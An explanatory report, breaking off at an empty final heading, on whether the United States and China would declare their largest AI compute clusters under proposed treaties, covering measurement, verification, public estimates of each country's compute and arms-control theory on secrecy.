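# Whether the United States and China would declare their largest AI clusters to an international body

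## What would a country have to declare?

An AI cluster is a large group of specialised chips networked to work on one task, usually training or inference. Training adjusts an AI model's internal numbers using huge amounts of data, and inference runs the finished model for its users. A data centre is a building that may house one or more clusters. Building the most capable models takes thousands of chips working for months, so anyone who knows the location and size of the largest clusters has a fair idea of who could build such a model.

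Several proposed AI treaties would oblige each state to declare the AI clusters on its territory or under its control in a formal report to an international body or to another state. The international body would keep these reports in a registry. No treaty in force appears to contain such a duty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that many existing international initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. There is also no body to receive the declarations. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the nuclear treaties could rely on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, whereas an AI treaty would have to create its own body.

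### How to measure a cluster

Chips differ widely in speed, so the number of chips in a cluster is a poor guide to its size. Size is better measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put it at 989 trillion arithmetic operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A cluster's size is the sum over its chips, so 20,000 chips with half the speed of an H100 would go into the registry as 10,000 H100-equivalents.

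AI clusters vary widely in size. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, while the largest data centres hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected that a leading training run in 2030 could use tens of millions.

Besides speed, memory and the connections between chips matter in training. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability, think operations per second matter most. They still include a memory limit in their definition to stop people from spreading a forbidden training run over many small sets of chips.

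A declaration rule would also have to define where one cluster ends and the next begins. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they share a building, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work jointly on a task. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would therefore count as a single cluster of 24, even if they had never been connected. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count chips scattered over many places as one large cluster if one entity controls them all. They admit that this is unconventional. It would stop a company or ministry from staying under a threshold by splitting its chips between sites.

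### Why chips, and not software or electricity

A treaty could in principle ask states to account for some other resource that AI needs. Baker and colleagues compare the candidates by how specialised each is to large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. Algorithms and training data are fairly specialised, but they fit on a drive that a person can carry. Power stations are hard to hide, but their electricity goes to everything from homes to steelworks, and tracing all the uses of one plant's output is difficult. An inspector who wanted to account for electricity would have to pry into a great deal of activity unrelated to AI.

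Chips do reasonably well on both counts. They are specialised, are used by the thousand, and sit in buildings with heavy cooling and often a dedicated electrical substation. They also come from very few firms. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive nuclear goods that states already control.

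The weak point is that chips are only a proxy for what an AI system can do, and the relationship between the two changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that took sixteen H100-equivalents would take fewer than two after two years. They propose restricting research into better algorithms, which is a far larger demand than a declaration, and they say they are not excited about it. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed threshold will work for ever, and see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced AI while others prepare defences. Belfield concedes that there would be much less reason for his whole scheme if training no longer needed huge concentrations of chips.

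If small clusters become dangerous, a simple reporting requirement would be weakened less than a ban, because a registry of large clusters would still be accurate, though less important.

### Owning chips and using them

What a government would reveal depends mostly on whether it declares ownership or use, a distinction drawn by Baker and colleagues. An ownership declaration covers who holds how many chips and where, but not what the chips compute. It could list individual chips, though Baker and colleagues don't think that strictly necessary, or give only a national total. A use declaration covers what a cluster actually did. In their scheme, it includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, and in effect the model itself), the training data, data from the model's use, the training code, and technical records such as how hard the chips were working.

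Baker and colleagues call ownership declarations the less sensitive kind. Weights and algorithms are an AI company's core property, and whoever obtains them gains directly, while a list of data centres gives a competitor much less. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such a list could give an enemy targets, but they answer that the United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar risk and still told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

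A list of clusters seems less sensitive than the weights of a leading model, but those weights are so sensitive that a government might still regard the list as a military secret.

For use declarations, Baker and colleagues rely on technology that lets an outsider test material without seeing it, and don't expect anyone to hand the material over openly. One option is Confidential Computing, a feature of some chips already on the market. Both sides agree in advance on a program, encrypt their inputs, and get back only the program's result, which might be just a yes or no. Another option is a small set of computers that both sides have physically secured, so that a lot of information can go in but very little can come out. Baker and colleagues think present versions of Confidential Computing are probably hackable, and that such arrangements need much more research before a state should trust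 them against a determined rival.

### Declaring and verifying

A declaration is only a statement by an interested party. Verification means separately checking that it is accurate and that nothing large is missing. The IAEA checks whether a state's declarations of nuclear material are correct and complete, and Baker and colleagues adapted its scheme into one with two checks.

A state might lie about how it uses a cluster, for instance by claiming that the cluster ran scientific simulations when it was actually training a model. Or it might truthfully report a use that the rules forbid and hope that nobody notices. So an inspector has to confirm that the chips did what the declaration claims, and then that the rules allow it.

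The other check is for what the state left out. The state might run unreported work on a cluster it reported, or own a cluster it never reported, either at a secret site or in part of a known data centre.

A verification system is about as strong as its weakest check, because a state that cheats will do so where it is least likely to be caught. Even a flawless audit of declared clusters achieves very little if a hidden one can do the forbidden work. Baker and colleagues find that a simple cap on how much computing power a state may own would require only ownership declarations and a search for hidden clusters. By extension, the same holds for a plain duty to declare. Neither rule requires the difficult inspection of workloads, but both require foreigners to search places where the state says there is nothing to find, so ownership declarations are harder to verify than some might hope.

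Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance. Three are technical and three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The human methods could begin with little preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A capable state could probably defeat the technical methods until much more research is done. The working paper is based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews and had not been peer reviewed, so it is better evidence of what the problem involves than of whether the solutions will work.

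Its scope is also modest by the standards of this debate. Baker and colleagues want to leave small users alone and focus on thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They suggest that negotiators might raise this threshold to hundreds of thousands of chips.

### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues propose something much stricter, a full draft agreement with numbered articles. Its purpose is to stop the development of superintelligence, and declaring clusters is one part of the agreement. They don't claim that governments are ready to sign it.

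The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. To make those limits enforceable, no one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. At realistic but optimistic settings, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared set of that size could therefore train small models freely but would find it impractical to train a forbidden one.

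Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each state would submit a register of every cluster above the threshold, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It would update the register at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until the body certified their destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Most clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into larger facilities, though their owners could still use them remotely.

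An executive council would govern this system, initially with the United States and China as its only members. Its decisions would need both countries' agreement, and each could also veto the Coalition Technical Body, the staff organisation that receives the registers and coordinates monitoring. Neither government could be outvoted, but declaring to the international body would in effect mean declaring to the other government. The technical body would pass information about declared training runs to Washington and Beijing, and inspectors from both countries would have to be present and give written consent before any run in the middle band could start.

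In an appendix, Scher and colleagues lay out a timetable for finding the clusters, with the largest first:

| Clusters above this size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for locating them | Time a cluster of exactly this size needs to reach the banned level |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines closely follow the right-hand column, with each group due to be found about when its smallest cluster could finish a forbidden run. A cluster of 5,000 could still finish one, since it needs little more than two days and its deadline is the tenth day. Finding the largest clusters on the first day also requires each government to know already where its own are, and intelligence services to know about the other side's. Scher and colleagues expect that work to happen before the agreement begins. Most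 of the world's AI chips are in relatively few facilities, so even the early deadlines would cover the majority of them.

Article V of the treaty gives states 120 days to locate every cluster above 16, but the appendix gives them two years to locate the smallest. The two can be reconciled if the register due on day 120 is a first version, based on owners' reports, that the authorities correct as they keep searching. A real treaty would have to say so, because otherwise a state with unintentional gaps in its register would be in breach after day 120. The drafters call their numbers guesses that need further study.

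### How other proposals compare

Proposals rarely limit the size of a cluster. Scholefield and colleagues found that most set their threshold on training runs, with figures ranging from 10²¹ FLOP in a proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil to 10²⁵ in one from the campaign group PauseAI. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, sixteen H100s would reach the lower threshold in less than a day and the higher one in about twenty years. A duty to report training runs is a use declaration, so the recipient would learn about clusters only indirectly, when one was used for a training run above the threshold.

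| Proposal | What a state or company must report or submit | Who receives it | How far outsiders reach in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and training runs above 10²² FLOP | A technical body under a US–China council, which shares reports of training runs with both governments | On-site inspection; American and Chinese inspectors approve runs |
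| If Anyone Builds It | The same clusters and runs | A new agency under a 15-member council | Continuous on-site checks of chip use, and up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country |
| Belfield | Very large training runs, data-centre usage, and the most advanced chips | National regulators, whose work an International AI Agency would monitor | Usage reports and audits, with inspections later |
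| Scholefield and colleagues | Models above a training-compute threshold | An international network of government AI safety institutes | Audits of models, security and company governance, with power to pause development |

The drafts in the top two rows share most of their wording but differ on voting and confidentiality. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would sit on the council alongside ten elected states, and a simple majority could order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The United States and China would each have one vote and no veto. In return, the agency would keep reports of training runs to itself unless it found a violation. A government most worried about its rival seeing its reports might prefer this version, while one most worried about being outvoted would prefer the two-member council.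 It is hard to see a design that would address both worries.

Belfield's version is the least demanding for a government to join. Companies would report to their own state, the international agency would check whether the state's system was sound, and inspections would come late in a sequence that he expects to take years or decades. It also gives a state the most room to shield a favoured company or a military project, because the agency would learn about clusters mainly from the national regulator.

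All four proposals pair the reporting of clusters with audits, rules on training, or control over who may buy chips. A narrower duty to declare only the ownership of clusters with thousands of chips or more would have to combine the register from Scher and colleagues with a threshold closer to the one in the RAND paper.

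## How much do outsiders already know about each side's clusters?

Declaring a cluster reveals only what the other government doesn't already know, which for the largest clusters is less than one might expect. Analysts without access to secret material can estimate each country's share of the world's AI computing capacity and the size of many individual sites. Their estimates are much more certain for the United States than for China.

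### Each country's share

Recent estimates of China's share run from about 5% to about 15%, mostly because the analysts count different things.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the United States hosted about 75% of the combined performance of known machines as of March 2025, and China about 15%. In the same data, China's share doubled to 40% between 2019 and 2022 and then fell. The researchers couldn't tell whether the rise was real or resulted from finding so few Chinese machines. They also warn that a machine's location doesn't show who owns or uses it.

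Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, later tried another method, using customs records and figures for China's own chip production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* found, as of October 2026, that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The American share is growing. It was 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to yearly figures reproduced in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*.

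Counting by owner gives China less. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, leaving out smuggled chips. Counting whatever Chinese firms can use, wherever it sits and however they got it, gives more. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* gives the world total as about 20 million by the end of 2025, which would make China's share 14%, or anything from 9% to 24%. (ChinaTalk itself says about an eighth.)

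| Source | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Known machines by location, March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
| Epoch AI | Capacity by destination, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Epoch AI | Capacity by owner, end of 2025 | at least 71%, held by five companies | just over 5% |
| ChinaTalk | Capacity that Chinese firms can use, April 2026 | not estimated | about 14% (9–24%) |

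The lower three rows are more consistent than they seem. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, which adds about three percentage points to the 5% that Chinese companies own. ChinaTalk estimated in April that rented chips abroad make up more than a third of China's capacity, which adds about five more points, for a total of about 13%. This is only a rough check, and it isn't independent, because ChinaTalk takes many of its inputs from Epoch AI.

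ChinaTalk reached an estimate of 2.8 million both by adding up every source of chips and by working back from what Chinese models need. But its writers are confident only of the order of magnitude, which is a much weaker claim than their 90% range.

China's estimated share also depends on the unit of measurement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data to put it at about 11% by electrical power, which is higher than its share in H100-equivalents because Chinese buyers' chips do less work per watt. H100-equivalents also understate what some chips can do. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fit within American export rules, and these count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk argues that an H20 may be better than an H100 at running finished models.

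### Sizing one site: Abilene, Texas

Outsiders estimate national totals mostly from chip sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data splits Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue between chip models and divides by estimated prices. Analysts can then compare the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped four million Hopper chips and three million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025.

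Individual sites take more work to find. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database explains that the analysts usually begin with a news story or a company announcement. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings they found with an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has large cooling units outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.

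The cooling units are the most useful clue to a cluster's size, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. The analysts count the units and their fans, look up how much heat equipment of that type removes, and use that to estimate how much power the computers can draw. Permits also help, because a company normally needs an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the application often shows how many there are and how large.

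At Abilene, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, Epoch AI had six separate estimates of the power each building can draw. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the analysts settled on 147. They usually assume that a site run by this kind of operator draws 1.4 times the power its computers need, with the extra going mostly to cooling. That leaves about 105 megawatts for the computers in each building. Crusoe, the developer, has disclosed that each building holds 50,000 Blackwell chips.

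According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the whole site had 824 megawatts of computing power in November 2026, or about eight such buildings and 400,000 chips. ChinaTalk counts one Blackwell B200 as about 2.5 H100s, which puts the site at about a million H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's figure of 1,019,000. The match is partly circular because Epoch AI also used Crusoe's disclosure, but it shows that a register entry for Abilene would add little to the public estimate of its size.

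Abilene is an easy case. Across all sites, Epoch AI expects a power estimate to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. Its analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building that couldn't use that much. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. Permits can mislead too. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that aerial photographs of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines at the peak, while the original permit covered 15.

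As of December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Analysts are most likely to miss sites below 100 megawatts, though one such site can hold tens of thousands of H100-equivalents.

### Why the Chinese figures are weaker

The satellite method used in Texas also works in Inner Mongolia, with some limits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre near Hohhot had 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing power as of August 2026. The analysts judged that one building was running because moving fan blades had left streaks of colour in satellite images and cars were parked out front. They dated another building's opening from a local government notice about a completion filing, adding three months for installing servers.

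Outsiders can't see inside the racks, so they multiply each building's capacity by 76%, the reported occupancy rate for racks across the surrounding development zone. If the true rate at Horinger were 95%, their estimate would rise by a quarter.

The type of chip matters even more. Horinger has 21% of Abilene's computing power in megawatts but only 8% of its H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI assumes the building is full of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Nvidia Blackwells drawing the same power would come to about 210,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's assumption is reasonable because Huawei owns the site. But where an owner might have bought Huawei chips, older Nvidia chips or smuggled new ones, an analyst who guessed wrong could misjudge the site's computing capacity by a factor of two or more, even after counting every cooling fan correctly.

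American companies often disclose details of their clusters, as Crusoe did, to impress investors or customers. Chinese companies say less. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. That would be about 80,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's conversion for that chip, roughly as much as Horinger holds today. The figure comes from unnamed people familiar with the plan, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

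Developers also disclose little about the chips used to train their finished models. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* checked the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform and found only one notable developer, Zhipu, that said it had trained on Huawei chips. Many press reports say DeepSeek has also trained on them.

Official Chinese figures don't fill the gap. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) recounts that the government set a target of 300 exaflops (300 billion billion operations a second) of national computing capacity for 2025. That is a goal for the whole country, not a count of chips. It is also stated in 32-bit operations, while developers now mostly train leading models on 8-bit numbers. An analyst can't convert the target into H100-equivalents without knowing which chips are supposed to provide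 the capacity.

Outsiders also lack a reliable count of the chips China makes itself. Huawei is not a listed company, so there is no equivalent of Nvidia's quarterly accounts. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. The number depends on how many working chips the foundry SMIC gets from each wafer, and SemiAnalysis describes SMIC's yields as poor. Memory limits how high the true figure could be, because advanced chips need high-bandwidth memory and China makes little of it. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's whole domestic supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

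Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds. They leave China out of their chart of planned clusters because they know too little about its projects.

### Chips in Malaysia, users in China

Computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad can be counted under two countries or under none. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November 2026, estimates that it makes up about a fifth of the computing capacity available to China. Seven months earlier, ChinaTalk had put the share at more than a third. The writers built a new model between the two estimates, so the lower figure isn't evidence that Chinese firms were renting less.

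They estimate that the rented clusters suitable for training leading models total about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If that is a fifth of the compute available to China, the total is around six million, twice the April estimate. Some of the increase must be real growth, but it is hard to say how much.

Three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at locations with links to Chinese tenants. Even there, analysts have to infer who the tenant is. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer it describes only as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

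If a treaty made each state declare the clusters on its territory, those in Johor would appear in Malaysia's report, provided Malaysia had signed. Under a rule based on control, someone would have to decide whether a tenant on a five-year lease controls the chips. Leases also change faster than buildings. In early November 2026, Oracle cancelled a lease that would have given the Chinese company Tencent 100,000 chips, after American officials objected. A register that didn't list tenants could be accurate about every building in China and still miss a fifth of the computing capacity Chinese firms use.

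### What a declaration would add

Neither government publishes what its intelligence services know about the other's clusters, so any account of this is inference. An intelligence service can do whatever Epoch AI does, and it also has better satellites, informants and intercepted messages. It very probably knows where the other side's largest data centres are, how much power they can draw and when each building came into use. Beijing gets much of this from American permits and company announcements, without spying. Washington has to work harder, but China cannot hide a gigawatt site in Inner Mongolia.

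Chip counts by type are harder to get. The public estimate for Abilene is already good. To count the chips at a Chinese site, an intelligence service would need a source in the company, in its supply chain or on its network. It is unlikely to have one at every site, and elsewhere it would have to estimate from cooling equipment, much as private analysts do.

Outsiders know more about who owns American clusters than about who owns Chinese ones. They can usually name the American company that owns the chips at a large site, though Epoch AI notes that AI developers' deals to rent capacity there are often secret. Epoch AI publishes estimates of how much computing five American developers use but none for Chinese developers, and its ownership data group all mainland Chinese buyers into a single category.

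Spare capacity is probably the hardest to observe. Cooling equipment sets an upper limit on what a building can run, but it doesn't show how many racks are empty, and chips stored in a warehouse give off no heat. A rival would want to know the size of this reserve, because a state with a large one could expand a training project faster than its visible sites suggest. Ownership declarations that listed chips wherever they were kept would reveal it, if someone could check them.

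The United States would reveal fairly little by declaring its large commercial clusters. The list would mostly confirm public estimates and clarify how tenants divide the capacity, which is more a commercial secret than a military one. The United States would reveal more by declaring the small sites that analysts overlook and any clusters the government runs for defence or intelligence, where permits and press releases are less useful to outsiders.

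China would reveal more than the United States by declaring its clusters, mainly by disclosing its total computing power. Outsiders have already located its largest sites, but ChinaTalk's estimate of the total ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. An accurate figure, broken down by chip type, would show Washington how many working chips Huawei is producing and how well American export controls are holding, neither of which satellites can determine.

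## Why would either government want to hide the size of its compute?

The argument for secrecy rests on four claims. A declaration is of little use unless someone can check it. Checking it reveals more than the declaration does, because an inspector who counts chips also sees the building, its guards and whatever else goes on there. The other government could use that extra knowledge to attack or to plan its own build-up. It can't fully rule this out by promising beforehand not to. If all four claims hold strongly enough, two governments that would both gain from a register may still refuse to join one.

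Coe and Vaynman (2019) formalized this reasoning in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They asked why two states would run an expensive arms race when they could in principle agree to the same balance of power without one. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting the other inspect whatever it likes, so they tried to explain why states so rarely allow that.

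### Two inequalities

In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. Let t be the chance that the watching state detects an attempt to arm in any one period. More openness means a higher t. A deal that depends on openness needs both

t ≥ t_min

t ≤ t_max

The lower limit, t_min, is the least openness that makes cheating unattractive. The upper limit, t_max, is the most openness the watched state can safely allow. If t_min is higher than t_max, no level of openness meets both limits, so there is no deal.

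The lower limit comes from comparing what a cheat stands to lose with what it stands to gain. Ignoring the small discount between one period and the next, cheating doesn't pay if

[λ + t(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one period, G is the value of success, and k is the cost of trying. S is the reward that a cheating state loses if caught, and it can be at most the total that the two sides save by avoiding an arms race. The watching state finds out about the attempt either because it succeeds and the new weapons become obvious, or because it fails and monitoring catches it.

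Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. Then t must be at least 22% if an attempt has a 10% chance of success, and at least 63% if it has a 20% chance. These numbers are invented, but they show how steeply the need for monitoring can rise when a rival can arm quickly.

The upper limit on openness, t_max, depends on what each side could get by openly breaking the deal. The watching state could use what it has learned to attack or start building, and the watched state could shut the inspectors out and race. A deal survives only if these two options together are worth no more than what the two states have to share in peace. More openness makes the watching state's option more valuable, and beyond t_max the combined value is too high for the deal to survive.

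In the model, if openness revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspecting state would learn of any cheating at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying one. Distrust therefore blocks an agreement in this theory only when inspection would also reveal something of military use.

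The published model lets only one state arm, which fits Iraq in the 1990s better than it fits the United States and China. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend it to let both states arm, and the main results hold. They test the theory on Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure includes all the arming in cases where the trade-off appeared, and the trade-off may have caused much less than that.

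### What this means for clusters

If governments had to declare their largest clusters, one would cheat by leaving a cluster off its list. How closely the other would need to watch depends on what a hidden cluster could achieve before anyone noticed, and on how much intelligence services can see on their own.

Warships and aircraft were at opposite ends of this scale in the 1920s and 1930s. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without any inspections. These ships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new battleship soon enough from one source or another. Talks on limiting air forces failed. Factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to military ones, and photographs of airfields revealed little about a country's reserves or how fast its industry could expand.

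AI clusters resemble both battleships and aircraft. A gigawatt data centre is about as hard to hide as a battleship, while chips in a warehouse, or spread over many small sites, are easier to hide, like reserves of aircraft. A rule that covered only the very largest sites could perhaps rely on satellites and spies, as the naval treaties relied on spies. A rule that covered every cluster above a few thousand chips would need governments to be much more open. That need would grow over time if better algorithms keep cutting the computation required for a given level of ability, because a hidden cluster of fixed size would become more useful every year and t_min would rise.

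The overlap between civilian and military use matters less for declaring clusters than it did for aircraft. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the usual dilemma, in which states want to curb competition over a military technology without giving up its civilian uses. If states had to declare every large cluster, whatever it computes, inspectors wouldn't have to tell the two uses apart. The duty would also burden civilian users little, because it wouldn't limit what they build or run.

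Coe and Vaynman ask which other secrets an inspection would expose because they are "colocated" with the thing inspected. They compare two imaginary states. In one, civilian firms own the sites and a free press reports on them, so inspectors learn little else that matters. In the other, the military owns the sites and the government controls the press, so the same visit might reveal the condition of the economy, the extent of corruption or splits within the army. Most large American clusters fit the first description. China's largest sites also belong mostly to companies, but the Chinese state is far more closed, so by this theory Beijing would find inspections more dangerous. American officials have balked too. In the interwar talks they thought the United States would give away more than it gained from inspection visits, and they worried about what Japan might learn of the defences of the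 Philippines.

Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a government gives up no secrets by allowing an inspection if spying can be expected to have already revealed everything the inspection would. This is nearly the case for the largest American clusters, and for the locations of the largest Chinese ones.

An entry that reveals no secrets adds nothing to what the other side knows, but it still gives inspectors a definite claim to check. Harack and colleagues add that when a key input is finite, every unit a state accounts for reduces the amount it could be using for something else. That argument is weaker if China can make chips that nobody outside the country has counted.

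### Hiding weakness

Britain in the 1930s is the clearest case of a state that refused inspection because it was weak. In a 1932 memorandum, the Admiralty admitted that some stocks of war material had fallen to a dangerously low level, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". He was thinking of an ally, France, which Britain had guaranteed against a German attack. If France learned how little Britain had to back the guarantee, it would have reason to stop relying on it. Britain opposed inspections, and the attempts at general disarmament failed.

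China has much less computing capacity than the United States by every public estimate, so it could plausibly want to hide the size of the gap. Declaring a low figure could weaken Beijing's position in bargaining over AI, since Washington would feel less need to make concessions to a rival that was far behind. Foreign governments considering Chinese AI systems might also doubt whether Chinese companies could run them at scale.

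But because those estimates are public, secrecy can hide only the size of the shortfall. A declaration would reveal weakness if the true figure is near the bottom of ChinaTalk's wide range, but if it's near the top, it would reveal unexpected strength and raise awkward questions about where the chips came from. Outsiders can't tell which Beijing would be hiding.

Sometimes an institution wants to keep a secret that matters little to the state. In the 1980s the Soviet leadership concluded that its military resisted inspections mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. Inspections would embarrass the generals but barely affect the balance of power, and Moscow soon accepted them. A ministry with half-empty data centres might resist a register to avoid similar embarrassment.

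### Hiding a lead

The stronger side worries instead that disclosure would prompt its rival to try to catch up. Coe and Vaynman cite work by David Lindsey and Branislav Slantchev showing that a state may conceal its strength, even if this leads to war, because an opponent who knew of it would take effective countermeasures. For computing capacity, the countermeasure would be a crash programme, with the other government diverting money, electricity and chips to it.

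Revealing a large lead in compute could even provoke a conflict. Harack and colleagues quote a warning by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie that if a winner of the AI race became apparent, competition could turn into conflict driven by "desperation and fear". They also cite Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a country close to a decisive surprise-attack weapon might have reason to renounce it, if it could find a way, before a frightened enemy struck first.

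Fear of setting off a crash programme is a weak reason to hide America's total compute, because the American lead is already public. If the overall gap were enough to set one off, secrecy now would come too late. Washington could still hide how much capacity it controls for military and intelligence work, and how much it could concentrate on a single project. An ownership declaration that included government clusters would reveal the first but give only hints about the second.

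Schelling's point also supports openness. A government that is ahead but isn't planning to use its lead for a sudden breakthrough would want the other side to know it has no such plan. To show this, it would have to declare what its clusters do as well as how big they are, and declaring their use is much more sensitive.

### Whether silence gives the answer away

By one economic argument, this secrecy should collapse by itself. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers. They found that silence doesn't protect a seller, because buyers assume that anyone with good news would have shared it.

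The same logic applies to clusters. Suppose outsiders think a country has 2, 3 or 4 million H100-equivalents, each equally likely, and its government wants to look as strong as possible. If it says nothing, outsiders assume the average, 3 million. A government with 4 million would therefore publish its figure. Outsiders would then take silence to mean 2 or 3 million, with an average of 2.5 million, so a government with 3 million would publish too. Only a government with 2 million would stay silent, and outsiders could infer its figure from its silence.

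Coe and Vaynman accept part of this argument. They assume in their model that a state will publish any information that it would benefit from disclosing, with or without a treaty. American companies do this when they announce the size of their clusters to impress investors. Between governments, though, the argument can fail at several steps.

Disclosure can fail to start, because the government with 4 million publishes only if it benefits from revealing a large number. If it wants to look strong to its allies and harmless to its rival, it may prefer to say nothing, and then others can no longer infer weakness from silence.

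Another problem is that a state can easily show that it has something but will find it much harder to show that it doesn't, as Harack and colleagues note. A government could prove that it owned at least 3 million H100-equivalents by letting others count them, but it would struggle to prove that it didn't own another million somewhere else. The incentive to disclose that Grossman and Milgrom describe might therefore lead a government to reveal its strength, but it wouldn't help a government prove its restraint, which is what a treaty partner cares about most.

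A government may also hide the size of its compute for reasons unrelated to the size itself. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 and would have gained a great deal if other governments had believed it, but it still obstructed inspectors. Verification required access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes. Saddam lived in the palaces and the same office protected him, while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that he might be protecting his regime.

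So the Americans took silence as bad news, as the economists would predict. They were wrong, and the pressure never made Saddam open up fully, because he thought opening up was more dangerous than being suspected. Coe and Vaynman reject the popular account that he kept his enemies guessing to deter Iran, which would make Iraq an example of a weak state bluffing. They cite a study by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for that account and plenty against it.

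Even if every government declared its total compute to avoid what others would infer from silence, outsiders still couldn't work out where its clusters are or which chips they hold. But the pressure to disclose would be stronger if most countries had already declared, because a refusal would then stand out.

### A list of targets

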